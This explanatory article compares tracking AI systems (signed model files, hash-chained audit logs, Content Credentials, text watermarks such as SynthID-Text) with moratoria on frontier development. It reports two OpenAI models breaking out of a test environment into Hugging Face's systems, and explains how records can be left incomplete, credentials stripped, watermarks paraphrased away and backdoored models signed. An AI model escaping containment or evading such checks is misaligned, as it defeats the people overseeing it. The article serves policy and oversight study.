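# Provenance and Observability of AI Systems as an Alternative to Development Bans

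## What is tracked, and what a moratorium would stop

Provenance and observability are two ways to track artificial intelligence (AI) systems while companies continue to build them. Provenance is a checkable record of where a model, dataset, computation or piece of output came from and what people did to it. Observability is how well outsiders, or the people running a system, can tell what it is doing from the records and signals it produces. The main rival proposal is a moratorium, a halt to some defined class of AI development for a set time or until stated conditions hold. The debate is mostly about frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability at the time) and whether good enough tracking could make a halt unnecessary.

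### The two terms

Art dealers use "provenance" for a painting's chain of past owners, and computing borrowed the word with much the same meaning. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a note from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something. For an AI model, the entities are files such as the training data, the activities are processes such as a training run, and the people are whoever started the run. The note lists what a provenance system should support, including versions, processing steps, the derivation of one thing from another, and the provenance of provenance, meaning where the record itself came from. This last item is important for oversight because the company that built an AI model usually also writes the records about it.

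*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates lineage, the record of what happened to data, from provenance, the record of where it came from and under what rights. A company might log every cleaning step it applied to a collection of books and still not know whether it had permission to use them. In practice the two categories overlap. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) proposes fields for an AI bill of materials, an inventory of everything that went into a model, and lists two of them (who originated a dataset and the location it came from) under both lineage and provenance. Oversight requires the origin and the history of data, so the broad sense of provenance, which covers both, is the useful one.

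Observability comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, where Rudolf Kálmán introduced it around 1960. The state of a cart rolling freely along a straight track consists of two numbers, its position and speed. A position sensor is enough to recover both, since successive positions give the speed. A speedometer alone can't determine the cart's position, because two carts rolling at the same speed from different starting points always produce identical readings.

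In general, a linear system has a state x, which is a list of n numbers that changes according to x′ = Ax, and sensor readings y = Cx. The system is observable exactly when the stack of matrices C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, meaning that its rows give n independent pieces of information about the state. For the cart, n is 2, so the cart is observable with the position sensor, which gives rank 2, but not with the speedometer, which gives rank 1.

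Kálmán's theory pairs observability with controllability, which is whether an operator can move the system to the desired state. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a cart with a perfect position sensor and no motor or brake is fully observable, but an operator can't control its motion.

Programmers later borrowed "observability" for the logs and measurements they use to work out why a program failed, and the term was then extended to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, software or websites. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build such agents, uses it to cover structured logs of every model call, tool call, memory read or write, and branch in the agent's decisions. The term also covers traces, which are time-ordered records of the steps a system took on one task, linking each action to what caused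 it. Nobody has a rank test for an AI agent, let alone for a company, so observability in this looser sense is a matter of degree. The speedometer problem still applies, because if two different internal processes would produce the same log, nobody could tell from that log which one had occurred.

### Four objects of tracking

"Tracking AI" can mean tracking any of four rather different things.

An artefact is a model (a very large file of numbers, called weights), the data that went into it, or a text or picture that came out. People track artefacts to check whether a file is what its supplier claims. Tracking computation means monitoring chips and electricity to find out how many operations the machines performed, for whom, and whether the work was a training run or something else. A trace records the behaviour of a running system, such as the commands an agent typed and the websites it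 opened.

An organisation's decisions also leave records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a distinction, drawn earlier by Mökander and colleagues, between audits of a company's governance, of a model and of an application. On this view, who approved a deployment, which risks they assessed or waived, and what limits they put on its use are all evidence in their own right. The paper also points to a gap between general calls for traceability and the tamper-evident logs a company would need to demonstrate any of this.

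An organization can keep good records of one object and still know almost nothing about another. A model can misbehave even if the signature on its file is valid, and even a flawless log of an agent's commands doesn't show where its training data came from.

### One model, from chip purchase to copy

Suppose a company buys 20,000 AI chips. The sale leaves invoices, serial numbers, a delivery address and perhaps an export licence, which an outsider can use to estimate how large a training run the chips could support. If each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, ninety days on all the chips come to roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations. This total is the model's training compute, and some rules apply only when it exceeds a stated amount, called a compute threshold. But the chips could have spent those ninety days answering customers' questions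 instead, and the invoices would be the same. The outsider needs records from the data centre to tell which happened.

Next the company gathers its data. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* describes a bill of materials with fields for how the company collected, cleaned and anonymised the data, which licences apply, and whether the data contain sensitive personal information.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that records a training run while it is under way. The record covers the datasets, any base model, the settings, a snapshot of the software environment, the resources used, and finally the trained model with its metrics and logs. The platform acts as a neutral observer, so nobody has to rely on the developer, or on the developer's own code, to report honestly. A run on a cluster outside the platform would leave no such record.

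A company may use a finished model internally well before any customer sees it. Staff let it write code and run experiments for its successor, a practice called automated AI research. Traces can show what the model did and internal approvals can show who allowed it, but these records sit on the company's own machines, so outsiders have less evidence at this stage than at any other. Models used only internally can still cause harm outside the company. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

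Releasing a model creates more records, including a version number and the names of the people who decided to release it. The company may also watermark the model's outputs with a statistical pattern that a detector can recognise later. Business customers adapt the model and connect it to their own software, so after an accident an investigator would want to know who changed which setting, on which version, at which customer and with whose approval.

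Finally, someone copies the model. A thief might take the weights, or, if the company published them, anyone might download them, train them a little further and give the model a new name. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of the old one, so no file changes hands. Willison (2026) quotes a demand from Anthropic for a crackdown on distillation at "industrial" scale. Whoever makes the copy has no reason to keep the original's records, so any evidence of descent has to come from the copy itself, either from its weights or from the way it answers.

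### What people have asked to halt

The best-known early call for a halt is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for "at least 6 months". They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the call did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

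More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, and the institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among the first signatories. Fortune also noted that the letter did not explain how verification would work. In a later paragraph, however, the signatories asked for many of the tools needed for tracking: oversight of large pools of computing power, and provenance and watermarking systems, partly to trace leaked models. The letter therefore proposed both a pause and tracking, but the pause did not happen.

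On 22 October 2025 the same institute launched a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes its single sentence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

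The signatories are unusually mixed. They include Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, the retired US admiral Mike Mullen and five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with two other signatories, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures soon after its launch, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and 134,015 by August 2026, according to the institute.

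Signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell, whom Hardin quotes, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The wording partly supports both readings because it sets conditions for ending the prohibition but no end date. It also names nobody to decide when scientists agree or the public has been won over. The institute did commission a poll of the public and released it with the statement. In that poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The statement also leaves open how anyone would detect a breach, and researchers have since drafted a treaty that includes monitoring of AI chips for that purpose.

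Employees of the companies that build frontier models signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. They wrote that those companies could be close to automating AI research, that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause".

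The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison recorded a total of 1,324 by 2 August. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), relays a rough estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that signers made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's workforce, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. The senior signers matter more than those shares. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026) also lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and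 Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

People who agree on the tools disagree widely about how to use them. Among the OpenAI signers whom thezvi quotes, Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while Vie McCoy opposes stopping. Jason Wolfe would begin with more domestic transparency about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, but adds that transparency alone will not solve an international race.

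### Seeing and stopping

These proposals differ in what they would stop and in what would trigger or end the stop. A ban forbids a class of development with no set end. A conditional moratorium forbids it until a condition is met, as in the 2025 statement. A condition can also trigger the stop, as in *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme in which developers would stop when tests reveal dangerous capabilities in a model. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause after such a finding, and notes that the earlier calls for a moratorium were not tied to such tests.

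Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei used the word this way in a September 2026 essay, which *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) summarises as a call to slow down until safety research catches up. Under monitoring with continued development, companies choose their own speed while others watch, perhaps with guardrails, rules or mechanisms that limit particular harms.

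A moratorium is an action, while monitoring only produces information. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) describes the usual observability tools for agents as inherently retrospective because they collect data for later inspection and do not change what the agent does while it runs. Laws can have the same limitation. A US bill discussed in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* would require frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate and recommend changes. The draft gave nobody the power to make the company follow those recommendations.

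Some ways of halting or delaying AI models already exist. Nolan reports three cases from the summer of 2026: Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, officials' findings about GPT-5.6 forced OpenAI to delay its full release, and OpenAI shut off the prototype that had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. All three measures applied to models that already existed, whereas a moratorium on development would have to apply earlier, to the training run.

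A fair comparison is therefore between a moratorium and monitoring backed by the power to act on its findings, whether by halting a training run, withdrawing a model or cutting off access to chips. Whether that combination could achieve what a moratorium would, while other development continues, depends on how well the records resist falsification by a company or state, whether warnings come early enough to be useful, and who has the authority to act on them.

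## Signed records: what they can prove about models and files

The most direct way to give a model a checkable history is to attach a record to its files. These records depend on hashes, digital signatures and public logs, all of which programmers used for ordinary software long before anyone signed an AI model.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who has the right hash can check a file that came from an untrusted source.

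A digital signature lets people confirm that the hash came from the right person. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature on a message, but anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody who held the private key signed exactly this message, though that could be someone who stole the key.

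A public log makes misuse of a signing key easier to notice. Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but can't secretly change old ones. *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing project, uses such a log for models. Sigstore gives the developer a certificate that ties a key to an existing login identity and lasts only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into the log. A company that watches the log can spot a model that a rogue insider has signed in its name.

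### Signing a model

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to apply these tools to AI. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed the specification with companies including Google and NVIDIA.

A downloadable model is usually a folder. It holds the weights, often split over several files, along with settings and a tokeniser, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. The signing program computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole folder. The signature sits in a separate file, which the developer can publish next to the model without repackaging it.

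A user who downloads the folder checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of every file and compares the hashes with the manifest's list. Verification succeeds only if every hash matches, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that recommends the OpenSSF format. The user also has to decide beforehand whose signatures to accept, because an attacker can sign a tampered model with their own key.

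If the developer signs a model only at publication, an insider could alter the weights between training and signing, and the signature would cover the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible. Once the model is signed, a website that distributes it can't change it unnoticed. But *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that a file uploaded to two websites carries the same signature on both, so the log doesn't show which of them delivered it.

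NVIDIA, which built signing into its publishing process, has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. Signing was rare in two older studies of commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21 per cent. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that GitHub users had correctly signed 9.65 per cent of the commits they pushed themselves. Neither study measured signatures on finished models, but both suggest that few developers sign their work when signing is optional and takes extra effort.

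### What one training step does to the record

Suppose a model's 8 billion weights are stored in four files of 2 billion each, and a customer fine-tunes the model by training it a little further on their own data. In the simplest method, one training step replaces each weight w with w − ηg, where g measures how the model's error changes with that weight and η is a small number such as 0.00001. Most weights barely change, and rounding leaves some exactly as they were. But changing one bit in a file changes its hash, so in practice all four weight files get new hashes. Only files that the training did not touch, such as the tokeniser, keep their old ones.

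The new model behaves almost exactly like the original, but its hashes differ from the original's as much as an unrelated model's would. The original signature no longer verifies, so the customer has to write and sign a new manifest.

An honest customer can include the parent model's hash in the new record, and CoSAI proposes chains of signatures for this purpose. The signature proves that the files have not changed since a particular key signed them, but the model's ancestry is only the signer's claim. A thief who fine-tunes stolen weights can therefore leave the parent out or name a different one, and the signature will still verify.

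Signing also cannot prove that a model is safe. CoSAI separates claims about a file's integrity, about the process that produced it, and about its properties, such as a test score. Each has the form "as attested by identity A", and a user who catches A in a false claim can stop trusting A. The system therefore relies on reputation, backed by good records. CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A developer could train a model to misbehave whenever it meets a secret phrase, then sign it, and every check would pass.

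An outsider can test a claim that one model file was made from another by repeating the process and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tried this for quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Many people who run models on their own computers use quantised copies, usually made by someone other than the original developer. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything their protocol required for an exact rebuild.

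That figure is zero partly because the file format has no field for the software environment that produced the copy. For 148 of the repositories, the source weights and any calibration data seemed to be available. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and the exact recipe for each part of the model. Seven of eight files then matched bit for bit on one common type of processor. Disclosing a few more details would therefore make it possible to check many of these copies.

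A perfect match only links the copy to its source. If the source contains a planted flaw, a correct rebuild reproduces it. This check is practical for compression but hardly for frontier training, because repeating a frontier training run would take about as much computing power as the original.

### Inventories and data records

SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, now have AI versions that cover models, datasets, frameworks and configurations, according to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026). If researchers find that someone has poisoned a dataset, a company that keeps these records can look up which of its models used it. Without them, staff would have to work it out from memory and old scripts.

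An inventory lists contents but leaves out most of the process that produced them. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, note that neither format records which AI agent session introduced a change, which tools the agent used, or whether a person reviewed the result. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* warns against treating any of these documents as automatic proof that a system is safe.

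Data lineage records can be stronger if the developer makes them early. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes that developers enter the hashes of their training datasets in an append-only log before training begins. They could not then swap in a cleaner dataset after a lawsuit or an accident. The entry would prove that the developer had committed to that exact dataset by that date, but not that the training run used the dataset or that it used nothing else. Something outside the developer's control has to observe the run to show that, as the AIBoMGen platform does for training on its own machines.

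### The entry nobody wrote

Oversight also requires records of events, such as failed tests and approvals, and these need protection against later editing. The usual method is a hash chain. If rᵢ is the i-th record in a log, each entry also stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

where H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash thus depends on its own record and, through the previous hash, on every record before it.

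Suppose a company's log has four records: training ends, a safety test fails, a second test passes, and a manager approves release. The company gives the last hash, h₄, to a regulator. If someone later changes "fails" to "passes" in the second record, h₂ changes, and so do h₃ and h₄. When the regulator recomputes the chain, it gets a final value that doesn't match the one it holds, so it knows that somebody has altered the log. The regulator needs its own copy of h₄ because a company with the only copy of the hashes could edit the record and recompute the whole chain.

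Now suppose that staff never log the failed test. The chain has three records, every link is correct, and the company deposits h₃. The regulator's checks all pass because the formula uses only written records, so the chain is the same as if the failed test had never happened. Numbering the entries doesn't help, since the company numbers only what it writes down.

Kainan and Hershman, who designed signed logs for coding agents, acknowledge this limit. They write that a valid signature does not show that the signer included every relevant fact or that the claims are true, and that their format does not prevent deletion. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) acknowledges that a similar design has a "fabrication-before-commit gap", meaning that someone could make up a record before it enters the log.

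Proposals for AI governance sometimes overlook the difference between tamper-evident records and complete ones. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) calls for records that are "tamper-evident and complete" and proposes anchoring them to a verifiable ledger. A ledger can make records tamper-evident, but completeness requires a second source that the log's owner does not control, such as an electricity meter or signed reports from the chips.

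### Content Credentials

Media files have the best-tested attached records. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, publishes the Content Credentials standard. A camera or image generator attaches a manifest of signed statements about how it made the file, including any use of AI, and editing software can add more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* dates the first consumer camera with the feature, a Leica, to October 2023.

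A checker can confirm that a manifest belongs to a particular file and that the file still matches it. TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* explains that this check does not establish whether the manifest's statements are accurate or what happened before the first signature.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that the C2PA standard falls short even of its own narrower security claims. Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so they could replace an image's timestamp without detection. They also changed the GPS location in a photo from a Google Pixel phone, because the phone leaves that part of the file unprotected. After a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another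 reported it as invalid. C2PA could fix these design faults and has already adopted some of the team's suggestions.

Removal of the manifest is harder to fix. A screenshot doesn't carry it, and many websites discard it when they process an upload. In a test recorded in the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with a credential to eight social platforms. All eight stripped the credential, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

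Later audits counted how often platforms label AI content. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, about a third. It repeated the test in March 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after European rules on marking AI content began to apply. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 resulting uploads, or 61 per cent.

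| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Share labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

Labelling has probably improved, but by how much is uncertain. Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the September test was small. Rijsbosch and colleagues also had experts identify deepfakes among real posts on topics such as war and elections. Platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of those deepfakes, which had a median of 160,000 views.

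The failures in the upload tests occurred even though nobody was trying to evade detection. In September, 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signs of AI origin. One reason for the failures is that platforms look for different signs. Meta's generator writes a standard tag that Instagram recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Pinterest read OpenAI's credentials but not Google's. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of C2PA's leaders, told Indicator that some platforms also read the credentials for internal purposes and show users nothing.

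Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their own posts where they could. The platforms had removed most of the original signals, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own detectors look for, which include watermarks. As evidence of progress on a larger scale, C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total combines credentials with watermarks and labels added by users, so it does not show how well credentials work alone.

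Because anyone can strip a credential from a file, a missing credential proves nothing. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) concludes that a checker who wants to deter removal has to treat every file without a record as suspect, which only makes sense if genuine photographs carry records too. Universal records would reduce privacy. Masnick (2026) relays a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker anonymously sends reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name and email address at installation, so the file might identify her.

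### Signatures that have to last

Signed evidence about an AI model may matter years after the signing. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed its checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, which is longer than this image kept passing its checks.

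Advances in code-breaking are another threat to signed records. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They did not name the affected algorithms, so the statement does not show whether any signature used for models or media is affected.

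A record that has to last should not depend on one signature scheme. If someone learned to forge signatures under an old scheme, a genuine signature from 2026 and a forgery from 2032 would look alike. The owner of an archive can prevent this by re-signing old records under a newer scheme, and logging them publicly, before the old scheme fails. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027.

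### Liability and untracked computers

In *Regulating AGI*, Steve Omohundro, who founded the safety company Beneficial AI Research, argues that every model and every piece of AI-generated content needs a reliable record of its history. The threat of lawsuits deters companies from selling dangerous products, but a victim can't sue an unknown party, and anyone can download an open model and fine-tune it anonymously on a home computer. Omohundro reasons that liability works only if people can establish who created a harmful AI system and who modified it.

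Omohundro grants that people with untracked computers can run models without accurate labels. He replies that harm usually comes from a model's actions in the world, which have to pass through someone else's system. Social networks and email providers could refuse content without a record, drone makers could block control by unlabelled AI, and cloud companies could log the hashes of models that people create on their servers.

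The cloud proposal is the most convincing part. A cloud company that sees a customer load one model and save another can record the link between them, which the customer's own signature could not prove. The social networks are much less promising, since they missed many files that openly carried AI signals. It is also unclear how an email provider would recognise a message from an unlabelled model, since the message can look just like one a person typed. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a related proposal for AI services to keep records linking each output to a user's account. The method fails when people run open models on their own machines.

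The first step of the argument is also too strong. If a hospital's AI system injures a patient, the patient knows which hospital to sue. Provenance helps the court divide the blame between the hospital, the software supplier and the developer of the model. It is essential only when the person who used the model is anonymous, and that person has a strong motive to remove the record.

Frontier developers are few and publicly known, so a court could easily find them. The court would need evidence of what they knew and did before the harm, but much of it would come from internal logs, and staff could have left out the worst entries. A successful lawsuit would also come too late to prevent the harm. Omohundro would rather prevent harm with software that lets an AI system act only after the system proves mathematically that the action obeys set rules.

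## Experiments on watermarks and on tracing a model's origin

Researchers have mainly tested two ways to trace the origin of a text, picture or model that has no reliable record attached: checking output for a watermark that the model's developer built in, and comparing a suspect model with its possible parent for similarities.

### A watermark made of word choices

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a text watermark that later studies still use for comparison. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a token at random according to those probabilities.

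The watermark changes the scores just before the model picks the next token. A program hashes the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a small constant to the score of every green token. If several words fit equally well, the model will probably pick a green one, but if only one word fits, as "Obama" does after "Barack", its score is so far ahead that the added constant makes almost no difference. The lists change with every token, so no word is always favoured and a reader is unlikely to notice the pattern.

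Anyone who knows how the program makes the lists can rebuild them and count the green tokens in a text, without access to the model. Call this count G, the total number of tokens T, and the share of the vocabulary on the green list g. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use about gT green tokens. The test measures how far the count exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

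If half the vocabulary is on the green list, an ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens has 30 more than expected, which gives a z-score of about 4.2.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text when z was above 4, which happens by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 unmarked texts. Even at this strict threshold, a detector that checked a million human texts would flag about 30 of them. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many marked texts are in the collection. If it also held 1,000 marked texts and the detector caught nearly all of them, about 3 per cent of the flags would be wrong, compared with about half if it held only 30.

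Longer texts are easier to identify because z grows with the square root of the length. If 65 per cent of the tokens are green, z is 2.1 for 50 tokens, 4.2 for 200 and 8.5 for 800.

In the original experiment, the small language model OPT-1.3B generated about 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens each, and the detector identified 98.4 per cent of them. The misses were typically passages of memorised text, where the model had few choices of next token.

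The false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000 comes from a calculation that treats each token as independent evidence. Repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name 20 times gains 20 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. In tests on 500 texts, *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the z-test produced more false positives than theory predicted.

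### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, replaces the bonus with a tournament. The program draws many candidate tokens using the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a 0 or a 1 for each candidate. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher number advances, with ties broken at random. Each round uses new numbers, and the final winner becomes the next token. A detector that has the key recomputes the numbers for a finished text and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

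Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that Google tested the watermark on live traffic by comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) adds that the ratings showed no statistically significant difference.

This comparison tested the quality of responses and did not measure how often a detector would find the mark after people had shortened or edited them. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) also point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that Google ran the comparison itself, published only aggregate results, and used a mode of SynthID-Text that preserves the quality of each response by design.

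Detection studies have used the open-source version of SynthID-Text on open models, because outsiders can't run such tests on Gemini or Claude. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) compared SynthID-Text with other schemes before and after many kinds of editing. Nemecek and colleagues had two models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, answer 500 open-ended questions. Tamim and Khan tested only 30 watermarked texts in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026).

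| Study | Text tested | False-positive rate | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Watermark under Fire* | Unedited | 1% | 99.8% |
| | Small changes of wording or spelling | 1% | 86–94% for five kinds, 32% and 42% for two others |
| | Moderately paraphrased | 1% | 50% |
| | Translated into French and back | 1% | 23% |
| | Marked passage filling a tenth of a longer text | 1% | 4% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Unedited, 200 tokens | 1% | 39% |
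| | Unedited, 400 tokens | 1% | 56–59% |
| Tamim and Khan | Unedited | 5.4% (10 of 184 paraphrased human texts) | 20% (6 of 30) |

The results for unedited text range from 20 to 99.8 per cent, so no single figure describes how well SynthID-Text works. Tamim and Khan's detector could return "uncertain", and did so for 80 per cent of the marked texts, so their low figure partly reflects where they set the thresholds. The other two studies used different models, prompts and text lengths. The choice of model probably matters a lot, since some chat models assign almost all the probability to one next word, which leaves little room to embed a watermark.

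A false-positive rate of 1 per cent is also far too high for many uses, because a detector would wrongly flag 10,000 in every million human-written texts, compared with about 30 at Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold. A stricter threshold would lower every detection rate in the table.

Watermarks are particularly hard to detect in computer code. Nemecek and colleagues measured detection by the probability that a marked sample scores higher than an unmarked one, so that 0.5 is chance. Prose reached 0.78 and 0.82 on the two models, but code reached only 0.55 and 0.57. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the code samples were the same, character for character, with and without the watermark. Many users had worried that a watermark would break their code. The share of programs that passed their tests fell by 3.1 percentage points on Llama and did not fall on Gemma. For oversight, poor detection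 is a bigger problem than broken code, because AI agents do so much of their work by writing code.

Watermarks survived editing somewhat better in more recent studies. *ByteMark* (2026) deleted 15 per cent of the words in texts watermarked with SynthID, or inserted a similar share of random tokens, and the detector still scored them higher than human texts more than 99 per cent of the time. The paper cautions that a detector may still miss many edited texts if its threshold was set on unedited ones.

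Better detectors can recover some of the loss. In *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a detector that used a single z-score for the whole text found 42 per cent of marked texts after one paraphrase, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A detector that examined the text in sections, some of which the paraphrase had barely changed, found 84 per cent. Tamim and Khan could not detect the SynthID-Text mark in 58 of 59 paraphrases, but those paraphrases came from only six original texts.

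### Checking Claude without the key

Anthropic began adding a version of SynthID-Text to Claude's output in August 2026. The detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. A positive result indicates that Claude probably processed the text, but Claude may only have translated or edited something a person wrote. A negative result is weak evidence that Claude was not involved, since the text may be too short or too heavily edited for the detector to find the watermark.

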